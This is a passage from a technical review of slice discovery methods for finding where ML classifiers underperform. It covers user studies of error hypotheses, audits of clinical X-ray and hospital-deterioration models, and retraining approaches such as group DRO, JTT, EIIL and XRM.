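Domino scored highest in SpotCheck despite the strictest definition of success, probably because the classifiers there fail almost completely on the planted slices and have no other weaknesses for the search to find instead.

Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise found that weak slices, such as those with few wrong labels, were the hardest to discover. Their benchmark also includes the slices that Yu and colleagues found were not failures, which no method should be expected to report.

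The number of slices has the opposite effect. Plumb and colleagues say the earlier benchmark plants only one slice per model, and warn that this may make its results too optimistic. Some of the benchmark's settings do have more than one, but none has three unrelated slices in one model. With several slices per model, the 36% would probably have been lower.

The 36% and 38% figures seem to be close by coincidence. The COCO test requires recall, unlike the earlier benchmark, but it also uses larger failures.

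### Planted and natural slices

Ordinary classifiers rarely fail because someone mislabeled every training example in a slice. Plumb and colleagues planted slices this way because the alternatives did not work reliably. In a separate set of 50 configurations, giving each image in a slice a 50% chance of a wrong label planted all the intended slices in 36 cases, and a 30% chance did so in five. Leaving the slice out of the training data planted none, presumably because a classifier that has seen many other squares also recognizes the missing ones. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether slices planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones.

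Wrong labels probably make slices easier to find. A classifier trained on them fails on nearly every member of the slice, whereas the classifier in the chest drain case still detected many of the untreated patients. The classifier trained on wrong labels must also learn to recognize the slice to treat it differently, so its features have to represent the slice, which they need not do when a slice is merely rare. This would particularly help PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which search those features.

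Results from Domino's benchmark give this view some support. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* reports that Domino's precision-at-10 on photographs was 60% for noisy-label slices and 40% for rare ones, with similar gaps on X-rays and EEGs. But Yu and colleagues measured about 52% for both types of slice on photographs. Neither comparison includes slices whose labels are all wrong.

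Planted slices may be harder to find than real ones, mainly because their definitions combine features arbitrarily. A slice might require a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text, and most embeddings are unlikely to group such images together. Many known failures of real classifiers depend on only one or two features, such as a missing chest drain. In photographs, a method may also find natural slices instead of the planted one.

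Plumb and colleagues also examined PlaneSpot's maps of unaltered classifiers and found that some known failures appeared as very small clusters or scattered outliers, which standard clustering algorithms are unlikely to return. Given this and the near-total errors in SpotCheck, the 88% is more likely to overstate than understate what PlaneSpot would find in an ordinary classifier. The COCO figure of 48% is a better guide, though it too comes from slices whose training labels were all wrong.

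A direct test would need natural data in which the true failing slices are already known. Chen and colleagues point out that no such data exists, partly because people define and label the attributes of the same images differently. Plumb and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need it. A person looks at the groups a method returns and describes where the classifier seems to fail, such as "zebras outside", and the researchers then check that description on new images.

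## What people conclude from the slices they are shown

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study led by Nari Johnson, Plumb and colleagues carried out a test they had proposed earlier, checking whether a model does worse on all the inputs that fit a group's description. Developers of slice discovery methods had rarely checked this for their own descriptions. A wrong description can waste effort. For example, a car company that wrongly concludes its model misses stop signs in snow might collect more snowy photographs or delay its launch in cold regions for no benefit.

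### Fifteen students and sixty groups

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize which kinds of object appear in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. They reserved three quarters of the photographs for the search. They searched the photographs of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) separately, so an error was always a photograph in which the model missed the object. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of the model's errors, for a total of 60 groups.

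Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning took part online. Each student saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. The screen showed a group's top 20 photographs, with errors outlined in red, and the model's accuracy on them. The student wrote one hypothesis about where the model seemed to underperform, marked the photographs that matched it and rated how hard the group was to describe. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

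In a pilot, students often joined two descriptions with "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal, so the instructions for the main study asked for a single concept. This follows the usual assumption that each group corresponds to one failure. But if a method had merged two failures, as PlaneSpot often did on the synthetic images, a student could report only one of them.

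To check a hypothesis, the team needed photographs that fitted it, whether or not the model got them right. They proceeded as follows:

1. Use CLIP to rank all the photographs of the object by how well they match the description.
2. Look through the top 80 and keep up to 40 that fit, following written rules and without knowing the model's answers. For "people feeding a giraffe", the rules required a person in the picture and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
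3. Compare the model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 that best match a plain description, such as "a photo of a giraffe".
4. Count the hypothesis as correct if the first figure is more than 20 percentage points lower.

The third step uses 100 photographs chosen by CLIP because CLIP seems to favor clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model recognized 88% of the 100 broccoli photographs that CLIP ranked highest, but 58% of all broccoli photographs.

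The team dropped 44 hypotheses for which it found fewer than 15 matching photographs, too few to estimate the model's accuracy, and kept the other 136. Even with 15 photographs, the standard error is about 13 points if the model recognizes 60% of them, so a hypothesis with a true gap close to 20 points could have a measured gap above or below 20.

The photographs also came from the held-out collection that the methods had searched, and the paper describes no step to remove those a student had already seen. Any overlap would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they are, because the groups contain more errors than usual.

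### How often the students were right

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, though the gap between Domino and PlaneSpot came close (p = 0.06). PlaneSpot is the team's own method, so unlike most of the earlier comparisons, this one did not favor the people who ran it.

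The 35% for random errors is how well people do without a slice discovery method. Someone who looks at 20 giraffes the model missed may guess that it struggles with distant or partly hidden ones, and such guesses are often right. Domino's benefit is therefore the difference between 35% and 73%.

The published percentages correspond to about 32 correct hypotheses out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors. These counts are inferred because the group sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 138 instead of 136. The significance tests treat the hypotheses as independent, but three students described each group and each source supplied only 20 groups, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent hypotheses would provide.

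By these counts, the team dropped 16 hypotheses for Domino and 19 for PlaneSpot but 9 for random errors, probably because the two methods led students to write narrower descriptions. The study therefore has the least evidence on narrow, rare slices, where the methods are most needed. If all the dropped hypotheses were wrong, the shares would fall to 53% for Domino, 33% for PlaneSpot and 30% for random errors.

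The results also depend on how the team gathered the photographs. They tried two other checks, both comparing the model's accuracy on the gathered photographs with its accuracy on all the photographs of the object. One also changed the search so that CLIP looked for photographs that matched the description better than they matched the object's name alone.

| Check | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors | All |
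|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 73% | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| Compared with all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% | 37% |
| Compared with all photographs, different search | 89% | 67% | 48% | 68% |

The order is the same in every row, and Domino's lead over random errors was significant each time, so the order is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Why a clear description can be false

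Students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs on average, compared with 9 for random errors. Earlier researchers had often treated such a match as a sign that a method works.

Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between how well a hypothesis fitted a group and whether it was correct. Of all the hypotheses from the two methods, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. With only about 85 hypotheses, the study could have missed a modest link, but probably not a strong one. Hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct more often than those from PlaneSpot's, but the two methods scored almost the same on fit and ease of description, so a user could not have told from looking at the groups which method to trust.

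Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of zebras, 200 of which include people, and a classifier misses 10% of the zebras whether or not people are present. It makes 20 mistakes on the photographs with people and 80 on the others. A method that groups similar errors might return exactly those 20, and a viewer would infer that the classifier fails completely on zebras with people, even though it recognized the zebras in the other 180 photographs with people.

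All of the errors in the group include people. To judge the classifier, the viewer needs to know how many of the photographs with people it gets wrong. The viewer cannot learn this by looking more closely at the 20, because it depends on the 180 that the method left out.

This is a selection effect. The methods choose examples partly because the model got them wrong, so the model's accuracy on a group tends to be lower than its accuracy on all the examples that fit the group's description. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods being designed to return groups with many errors. A higher γ in Domino probably strengthens the effect, because it leaves out more of the examples the model got right. Methods that test a description on every example that fits it, such as HiBug2, largely avoid the problem.

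### Different viewers, different descriptions

The three students who saw the same group often disagreed about what it showed. Their descriptions were all equivalent for 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all different for 30%. In one group, all three students saw broccoli on pizza.

Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and the team counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way, so a stricter rule would have produced even less agreement among the descriptions. Errudite's users similarly turned one error category into very different queries.

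*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, the Barlow paper, reports the same kind of disagreement in a larger study. In it, 312 crowd workers described 1,200 of the visual features that Barlow uses to define its groups, with five workers for most features. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of description and confidence were above 3 out of 5. Yet the short answers for one feature rated easy to describe included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like".

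The developers then tested Barlow on 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft (five engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists). In a one-hour session, each practitioner imagined preparing an ImageNet classifier for release and examined its errors on two classes. They used Barlow's usual display, with a decision tree two levels deep. The first class was one of five whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random.

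All 14 participants could describe the features for at least one class, and 10 could do so for both. Some of the others struggled because a feature combined two concepts, such as sky and wires, and some could not see how a feature's appearance related to its value. They wanted to see more than five examples. Participants also named likely spurious correlations, such as a "hair detector" that the classifier used to recognize seat belts. Their most common plan for fixing the errors was to collect more data.

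Nobody checked whether these explanations were right, and there was no comparison group. The participants' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence, especially since descriptions in the later study were often clear but wrong. A practitioner who collected more photographs of seat belts without hair might be solving a problem the classifier does not have.

### Testing ideas interactively

Another approach is to let people test and revise their descriptions as they work. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, introduced AdaVision, which adapts the idea behind AdaTest to images. It works as follows:

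1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text.
2. The software runs the model on these images, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.
3. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked images, preferably failures, so the results move toward images like those the model got wrong.
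4. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put the likely failures first.
5. GPT-3, a language model, suggests new descriptions based on the ones that have produced many failures.

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an ImageNet classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested an image captioning model on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools. Each person had two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with only the search by description, without the adaptive steps. The order was random, and each round used a different category. A description counted as a bug once the user had found eight failures for it in object detection, or ten in the other tasks.

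| | Full tool | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| People who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| People who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, out of 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

People also found nearly twice as many failing images with the full tool. For example, they discovered that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and that the classifier tended to predict a microwave in images with a kitchen countertop.

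As with AdaTest, these counts do not measure failure rates, because the tool steers toward failures. The study also compared two versions of one tool, so it does not show whether people would have done better or worse with a slice discovery method.

Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on new images. They took 30 descriptions found with AdaVision, five for each of six ImageNet categories, and 30 that Domino produced automatically. For each description, they searched LAION-5B using only its text and labeled the first 50 images that matched, leaving out any that AdaVision users had already seen. They tested two versions of Domino, one that fills in templates with the language model BERT and one that uses captions from the image captioning model OFA. The table shows the average failure rates of two classifiers.

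| Descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino rows exclude descriptions that were nonsensical, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or did not mention the right object. Gao and colleagues removed 62% of the BERT descriptions and 33% of the OFA ones for these reasons. One description that made sense was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images that matched it.

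Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's failure rates are close to the baselines, which include rates of 11.5% and 23.7% on the original ImageNet images. The plain descriptions are the fairer baseline, because ImageNet counts a prediction as wrong even if it names another object in the picture. Domino's descriptions found harder images than the plain ones did, especially for ViT-H/14, but by a much smaller margin than AdaVision's.

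Domino also had few errors to work with. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category, and ViT-H/14 misclassified about six of them, which Domino had to divide among five groups. With γ at 10, it returned groups without any errors, so the team raised γ to 40. AdaVision's users, by contrast, could search billions of images. These conditions may explain much of the difference from Johnson and colleagues' study, in which Domino was tested on a weaker model with more photographs, and people wrote the descriptions.

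Fine-tuning results support the view that the AdaVision descriptions captured real failures. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 for each description. Its accuracy on new images that fitted the descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Fine-tuning on 600 plain photographs of the six objects instead raised accuracy on the new images to only 82.5%.

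### Looking for counter-evidence

Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools let users check a hypothesis as soon as they form it. One of their participants wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. They also suggest that tools retrieve examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. They point out that most existing tools, including AdaVision, tend to retrieve the examples most similar to those that support the hypothesis. A user who already believes that a classifier fails on zebras with people would then see more failures of that kind and become more confident.

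In tables, a rule determines exactly which rows belong to a slice, so users can check a hypothesis by editing the rule. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a tool that proposes slices and lets users change their definitions and compare the results. Thirteen experienced data scientists thought aloud as they used it. They made heavy use of the editing tools to see how much each condition contributed to a slice's unusual results, and they particularly valued finding variables they had not expected to matter.

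Johnson and colleagues studied only students, using one model and five everyday objects, so it is unclear how far their results extend to other people and other data. Clinicians looking at X-rays, for example, might recognize patterns that students would miss. Some descriptions are also too vague to check, such as stop signs that are "far away from the camera".

Checking a dramatic claim takes few images. If a classifier recognizes 90% of zebras photographed with people, a random sample of five such photographs has a 92% chance of including at least four that it gets right, which would refute the claim that it always fails on them. Confirming a moderate gap takes many more images, as with any estimate for a rare slice.

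## Failures found in models that were not tampered with

A study of an ordinary model can show that a particular failure exists if someone checks the model's accuracy on all the inputs that fit the description of the suspected group. Unlike a test with planted slices, it cannot show how many failures the search missed.

### Expert labels and clustering on X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for subclasses on which three X-ray models did poorly. For the first model, a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital by location and appearance. The second used MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", and a radiologist had sorted some of the abnormal ones by type. For the third, the radiologist noticed a pattern in the model's errors on collapsed lungs and then labeled the cases by whether the patient had a chest drain.

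| Class | Subclass | Share of class | Result on subclass | Result on whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Cervical (in the neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | 91.1% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | 90.0% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.91 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal hardware | 11% | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.91 |
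| Collapsed lung | With chest drain | 80% | AUROC 0.94 | AUROC 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without chest drain | 20% | AUROC 0.77 | AUROC 0.87 |

The hip fracture model missed about 12 fractures in total, and about seven of them were cervical.

Rarity and bad labels do not fully explain the MURA results. Degenerative disease was the most common of the labeled types, so rarity does not explain the model's weak result on it. Bad labels help to explain it, since the original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. The model did better on metal hardware than on fractures, even though hardware was rarer and had less accurate labels. Metal is easy to see because it is much denser than anything else on an X-ray. Visibility may also matter in the chest drain results. Radiologists often miss small untreated collapsed lungs, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may reflect harder cases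 rather than the model's reliance on drains.

The team then tested whether clustering could recover the same subclasses. They divided the model's features within each class into two to five clusters using *k*-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centers. They picked a pair of clusters with very different error rates and more than 100 images each.

Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. Someone looking through the high-error cluster would probably notice how few had drains. Clustering also partly separated three CIFAR-100 subclasses on which the classifier did poorly. One of them, bears, made up 36% of one cluster and 6% of the other.

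Clustering failed on the MURA dataset. Degenerative disease, the model's weakest subclass, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to draw attention to it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that clustering costs less than expert labeling or error review but is not guaranteed to detect an important subclass.

### What Spotlight highlighted

d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight, which moves a single region through a model's embedding space in search of high loss, on six kinds of data. They named the resulting groups themselves.

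| Data | What the groups contained | How the team judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, labeled by perceived gender | Side views; young children; shadowed or partly hidden faces; dark-skinned faces in poor light; Asian faces | By eye, then with age and race labels |
| ImageNet photographs | People working; tools; green plants, often with an animal among them; food and people posing; dogs | By eye |
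| Amazon reviews | Spanish reviews; long reviews of novels; complaints about customer service | Words unusually common in the group |
| Film ratings | Action films rated by frequent reviewers; acclaimed dramas rated by occasional reviewers; unpopular action films and comedies | Records about the films and users |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | Questions on packet switching and civil disobedience | Topic labels and common words |
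| Chest X-rays | Images with the letter "R" at the side; images with very high contrast | By eye, without a radiologist |

The results on faces look the most convincing, because neither the classifier nor Spotlight had access to the age and race labels that later supported the team's descriptions. But those labels show only who was in each group, not how often the classifier was wrong on all children or all Asian faces, which is the figure a developer would need.

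Some of the ImageNet groups may be due more to ambiguous labels than to a weak model. The correct label for a photograph of a person at work, for example, might name the person, the task or a tool.

The descriptions of the film groups depend on few people. Of the 15 ratings that d'Eon and colleagues list for the second group, nine come from two users. The model may simply have had trouble predicting those two people's tastes.

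The Spanish reviews are a clearer case because the English-trained classifier's tokenizer seemed to work poorly on Spanish, which is a reason to expect the failure. GEORGE could find it as well as Spotlight, since one of GEORGE's clusters also contained many Spanish reviews.

d'Eon and colleagues regarded the last two datasets as ambiguous. Spotlight had picked out the two question topics with the highest average loss without access to the topic labels, but they found little other structure. In the X-rays, the letter "R" and the high contrast were also easy to notice among the images with the highest loss, so they doubted that Spotlight had helped. They also acknowledged that a radiologist might have recognized patterns they could not.

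The question topics are in one way better supported than the faces, because the team measured the model's loss on each whole topic.

The team included the ambiguous results to show that they had not picked only the favorable ones, but their table of dataset licenses also lists census and wine-quality data, for which they give no results. They warn that Spotlight can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none, so a search that finds nothing significant could give a false sense of security.

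### Audits of clinical models

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later audited the hip fracture model more fully in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* and compared it with five radiologists on 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. The model had an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists.

The team first checked groups defined by age, sex and type of fracture and found nothing unusual. The model scored 0.984 on cervical fractures, which the earlier study had identified as a weakness, and the radiologists scored 0.982. An error slice can therefore also be a group that people find difficult.

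A radiologist then reviewed the model's ten errors and noticed several misshapen bones. The team went back through all 400 X-rays and found six with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal renewal of bone. The model got half of these six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all the X-rays. This comparison avoids the zebra problem because the team also counted the abnormal bones that the model classified correctly.

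Six cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. But the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the ten errors had fallen at random, the chance of three or more landing on these six X-rays would be about 1 in 4,600. The radiologist could have noticed other patterns instead, but chance would be a plausible explanation only if the radiologist had considered more than 200. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that such an audit is meant to discover possible problems, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect.

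They also tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford. Its AUROC was still 0.980, but at the threshold set in Adelaide the model detected only 75% of the fractures, down from 95.5%. Lowering the threshold could restore the detection rate but would cause more false alarms. No search of the Adelaide data could have found this failure. The audit looked for abnormal bones only in the Adelaide X-rays, so the Stanford data are not evidence for or against that slice.

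*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* describes a similar review of errors on an external test set. The model made five false positives, some because it mistook growth plates, the zones where children's bones lengthen, for fractures. Its five false negatives were mostly subtle fractures. Doctors working without the model also mistook normal features of growing bones for fractures. Ten errors are enough to identify these patterns but too few to estimate how often the model fails on children with visible growth plates.

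#### AFISP

The largest of these clinical searches used hospital records instead of images. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, introduced AFISP, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. They applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients outside intensive care will deteriorate. They built the model themselves to imitate a system used in 19 hospitals, so the original may not share its failures.

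AFISP works as follows:

1. The user chooses the features that may define a group. Here there were 91, including more than 80 medical conditions, age, sex and how the patient was admitted.
2. AFISP finds the fraction of patients with the highest expected loss, given those features, and repeats this for smaller and smaller fractions. The model's AUROC fell from 0.986 on all 60,998 hospital stays to 0.919 on the worst 5%.
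3. The user sets a minimum acceptable score. Subbaswamy and colleagues used 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and the worst 10% of patients fell below it.
4. A rule-learning algorithm describes the patients in this subset with combinations of up to three features, such as "sepsis and anemia".
5. AFISP keeps the rules whose groups score significantly below the minimum, after correcting for multiple tests, and have a large enough effect size.

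This produced 13 groups, each with less than 5% of the patients. The lowest AUROC was 0.81, for patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. It was 0.83 for patients with sepsis and acute respiratory failure and 0.93 for patients transferred from nursing facilities. The groups overlapped a lot, as eight of the 13 involved lung disease or respiratory failure. Two rows of the published table have the same description but different numbers of patients (310 and 1,468), so at least one description must be wrong or incomplete.

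A low AUROC within a group of very ill patients may only mean that they are harder to rank. Across the whole hospital, the model raises its AUROC by ranking patients with sepsis above those without it, but this doesn't help among patients who all have sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues found, however, that adding training data from the weakest group raised its score to about the level of many of the other 12 groups, so a shortage of data explains part of that gap.

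The team also ran SliceFinder on the same model, which gives a rough idea of what AFISP left out. SliceFinder checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features and reported 748, including AFISP's 13. Most of the 748 resembled at least one of the 13, and the rest had relatively high scores. AFISP's list is therefore a reasonable summary of what an exhaustive search would return, but both searches used only the same 91 features and the same patients. All five hospitals belong to one network, and the team could not check the groups on patients from elsewhere.

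#### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

*Slicing Through Bias* comes closer to independent confirmation, because it found signs of the chest drain problem in X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health and Stanford. The team clustered each classifier's features and ranked the clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label.

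The classifiers gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung to X-rays with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite pattern in the weak clusters, with fewer drains among healthy lungs and more among collapsed ones, but this is probably a mistake.

The team next tested whether drains explained why the classifier performed differently for men and women. Among patients without a collapsed lung in the Stanford data, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The performance gap between the sexes was significant on the original test set, but not after the team equalized the share of men and women with drains. A non-significant result does not prove that the gap disappeared. The weak and strong clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases.

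The labels are also uncertain. In the radiologist's labels from the hidden stratification study, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the National Institutes of Health test set had drains. In the labels used here, partly from non-experts, the figure was 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women.

The search also suggested a new shortcut. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the team noticed that the best and worst clusters differed in how often the X-rays showed the cables of a heart monitor. They labeled 100 images from each cluster:

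| | Worst cluster, with cables | Best cluster, with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

This pattern would be expected if the classifier treated the cables as a sign of disease. However, the team had no expert labels for the cables and did not report a balanced test like the one for drains, so the finding is still a hypothesis.

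For skin lesions, the best example is a cluster GEORGE found of benign lesions that doctors had struggled to diagnose. Comparing performance across known attributes can miss this kind of group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared models' performance by age and sex on 32,259 skin images and found gaps of less than two percentage points. The same comparison on eye images found a 43-point difference between two age groups in how often the model missed retinopathy, a disease of the retina.

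### Which failures were already suspected

An expert could have predicted most of the failures in these studies. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues predicted that the models would do worse on subtle fractures and degenerative disease. *Gender Shades* had already documented failures on darker-skinned women before Spotlight returned dark-skinned faces in poor light. Most of the groups that AFISP found are patients with serious illnesses, and earlier work on a commercial sepsis model had found that it did worse in populations with more disease.

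Confirming a suspected failure is still useful, because people need to measure it before they can decide whether it matters. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the subgroup analyses in device applications generally require prior knowledge of the important groups. Automated search would help most where that knowledge is missing.

Four of the cases seem to have been surprises: the chest drains, the abnormal bones, the Spanish reviews and the heart monitor cables. A radiologist found the first two by examining the models' errors, while algorithms pointed to the other two. This count is a judgment, because the teams mostly did not write down what they expected before they searched. The searches are also hard to compare, since reading ten errors on hip X-rays is much easier than reading the mistakes among 20,000 reviews.

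In all four cases, a person had to recognize what the examples had in common. Drains and cables are visible on an X-ray, at least to a trained eye. With a fault that leaves no visible trace, such as sensitivity to one scanner's noise, a method could group the right images without anyone being able to tell what they share. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent such faults.

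## Retraining on groups the method has inferred

A person has to recognize what the members of a group share before describing it or collecting more data like it. Retraining doesn't require this, because an algorithm can use the groups as labels and train the classifier to do better on them even if nobody knows what they contain. This makes retraining a practical test of inferred groups, which an algorithm produces without annotators. If the groups capture where the classifier fails, the retrained classifier should fail less on them.

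Researchers usually measure the outcome by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Human labels define the groups, normally one for each combination of a class and the attribute spuriously correlated with it. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, water birds on land, supplies 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In CivilComments, a text benchmark, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which identities (such as Muslim or female) the comment mentions.

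### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Most of these methods pass their groups to the same training procedure, group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to make it effective for large neural networks. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that

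minimize max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B the other 5%, and training could produce either of two models:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, which has the lower average loss. Group DRO selects model 2, which is somewhat worse on the common group and much better on the rare one.

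The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model using the group losses weighted this way. If both weights start at 0.5 and η is 1, one step on model 1 raises B's weight to 0.80, so B's loss then counts four times as much as A's.

Group DRO does little for a network large enough to fit every training example, because the loss on every group is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large parameters a thousandfold, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, which fit the other groups at the rare group's expense. Stopping training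 early had a similar effect.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the methods below differ in how they supply one.

### Slices that people write

The most direct source of groups is a person who already knows about the failure. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets engineers write short programs, called slicing functions, that mark the examples that probably belong to a slice. One function might mark night scenes by their brightness, and another might run an existing bicycle detector to mark cyclists. The functions can be inaccurate or overlap.

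This method adds capacity to the network for each slice instead of using group DRO. One new component learns to predict whether an example is in the slice, and another learns features from the slice's examples only. The network then combines these features, giving more weight to a slice's features if the example probably belongs to the slice and the prediction from those features is confident. The network learns to recognize the slices, so it doesn't need the slicing functions after training, which helps if they are slow or rely on private data.

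The reported gains in F1 were as high as 19.0 points on individual slices and 4.6 points overall. These are the best cases, so they do not show what a typical slice would gain. In a test on artificial data, one slicing function was 80% noise, and the network largely ignored it. Engineers can therefore use rough functions, but they can only write them for slices they have thought of.

### Groups from clusters and mistakes

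GEORGE uses its clusters as the groups for group DRO and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster, so it needs no human group labels at any stage. Sohoni and colleagues proved that this can work about as well as training with the true subclasses if each subclass forms its own bell-shaped cluster and the algorithm has access to the right features. Real embeddings rarely meet these conditions exactly.

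Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped the clustering. Their method, JTT, works in two stages:

1. Train a classifier for a limited number of passes through the data (epochs), and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new classifier on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

The first classifier has to stop training early, since a fully trained one would make almost no mistakes on its training data. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the water birds on land. Those images made up 19.1% of the list, which implies that it had about 257 images. If λ were 50, water birds on land would rise from 1.2% of the training examples to about 14%.

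Keeping the list fixed mattered because updating it often during the second stage lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues got 77.1% when they updated it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

EIIL, from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, splits the training data into two environments on which a first classifier behaves as differently as possible. Imagine multiplying all the classifier's raw outputs by a number w, which makes its predictions more or less confident. If it relies on the background, then raising w lowers the loss on birds in their usual surroundings, because the classifier is right about them. On birds in unusual surroundings, lowering w lowers the loss. EIIL gives each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e and adjusts these probabilities to maximize

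‖∂R_e/∂w‖ at w = 1, where R_e = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here Φ(xᵢ) is the classifier's output, ℓ is the loss and N is the number of examples. The expression is large when a small change in w would change the loss a lot. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the birds with unusual backgrounds into the same environment. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation that separated the first classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, much as JTT does.

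All three methods need a first classifier whose mistakes or features reveal the shortcut, but an ordinary classifier gets about 60% of the worst Waterbirds group right, so its mistakes would reveal less than half of that group. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, therefore make the first classifier worse on purpose. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. For every example, it checks the answer of the network that did not train on it. If that answer is wrong, XRM may replace the example's label with the wrong answer, with probability

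(p − 1/n) × n / (n − 1)

where p is the network's confidence and n is the number of classes. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and one made with 55% confidence does so 10% of the time. Each network thus learns from the other's confident mistakes, and both rely more and more on the shortcut. In the end, XRM puts an example in one environment if either network gets it wrong and in the other environment if both get it right.

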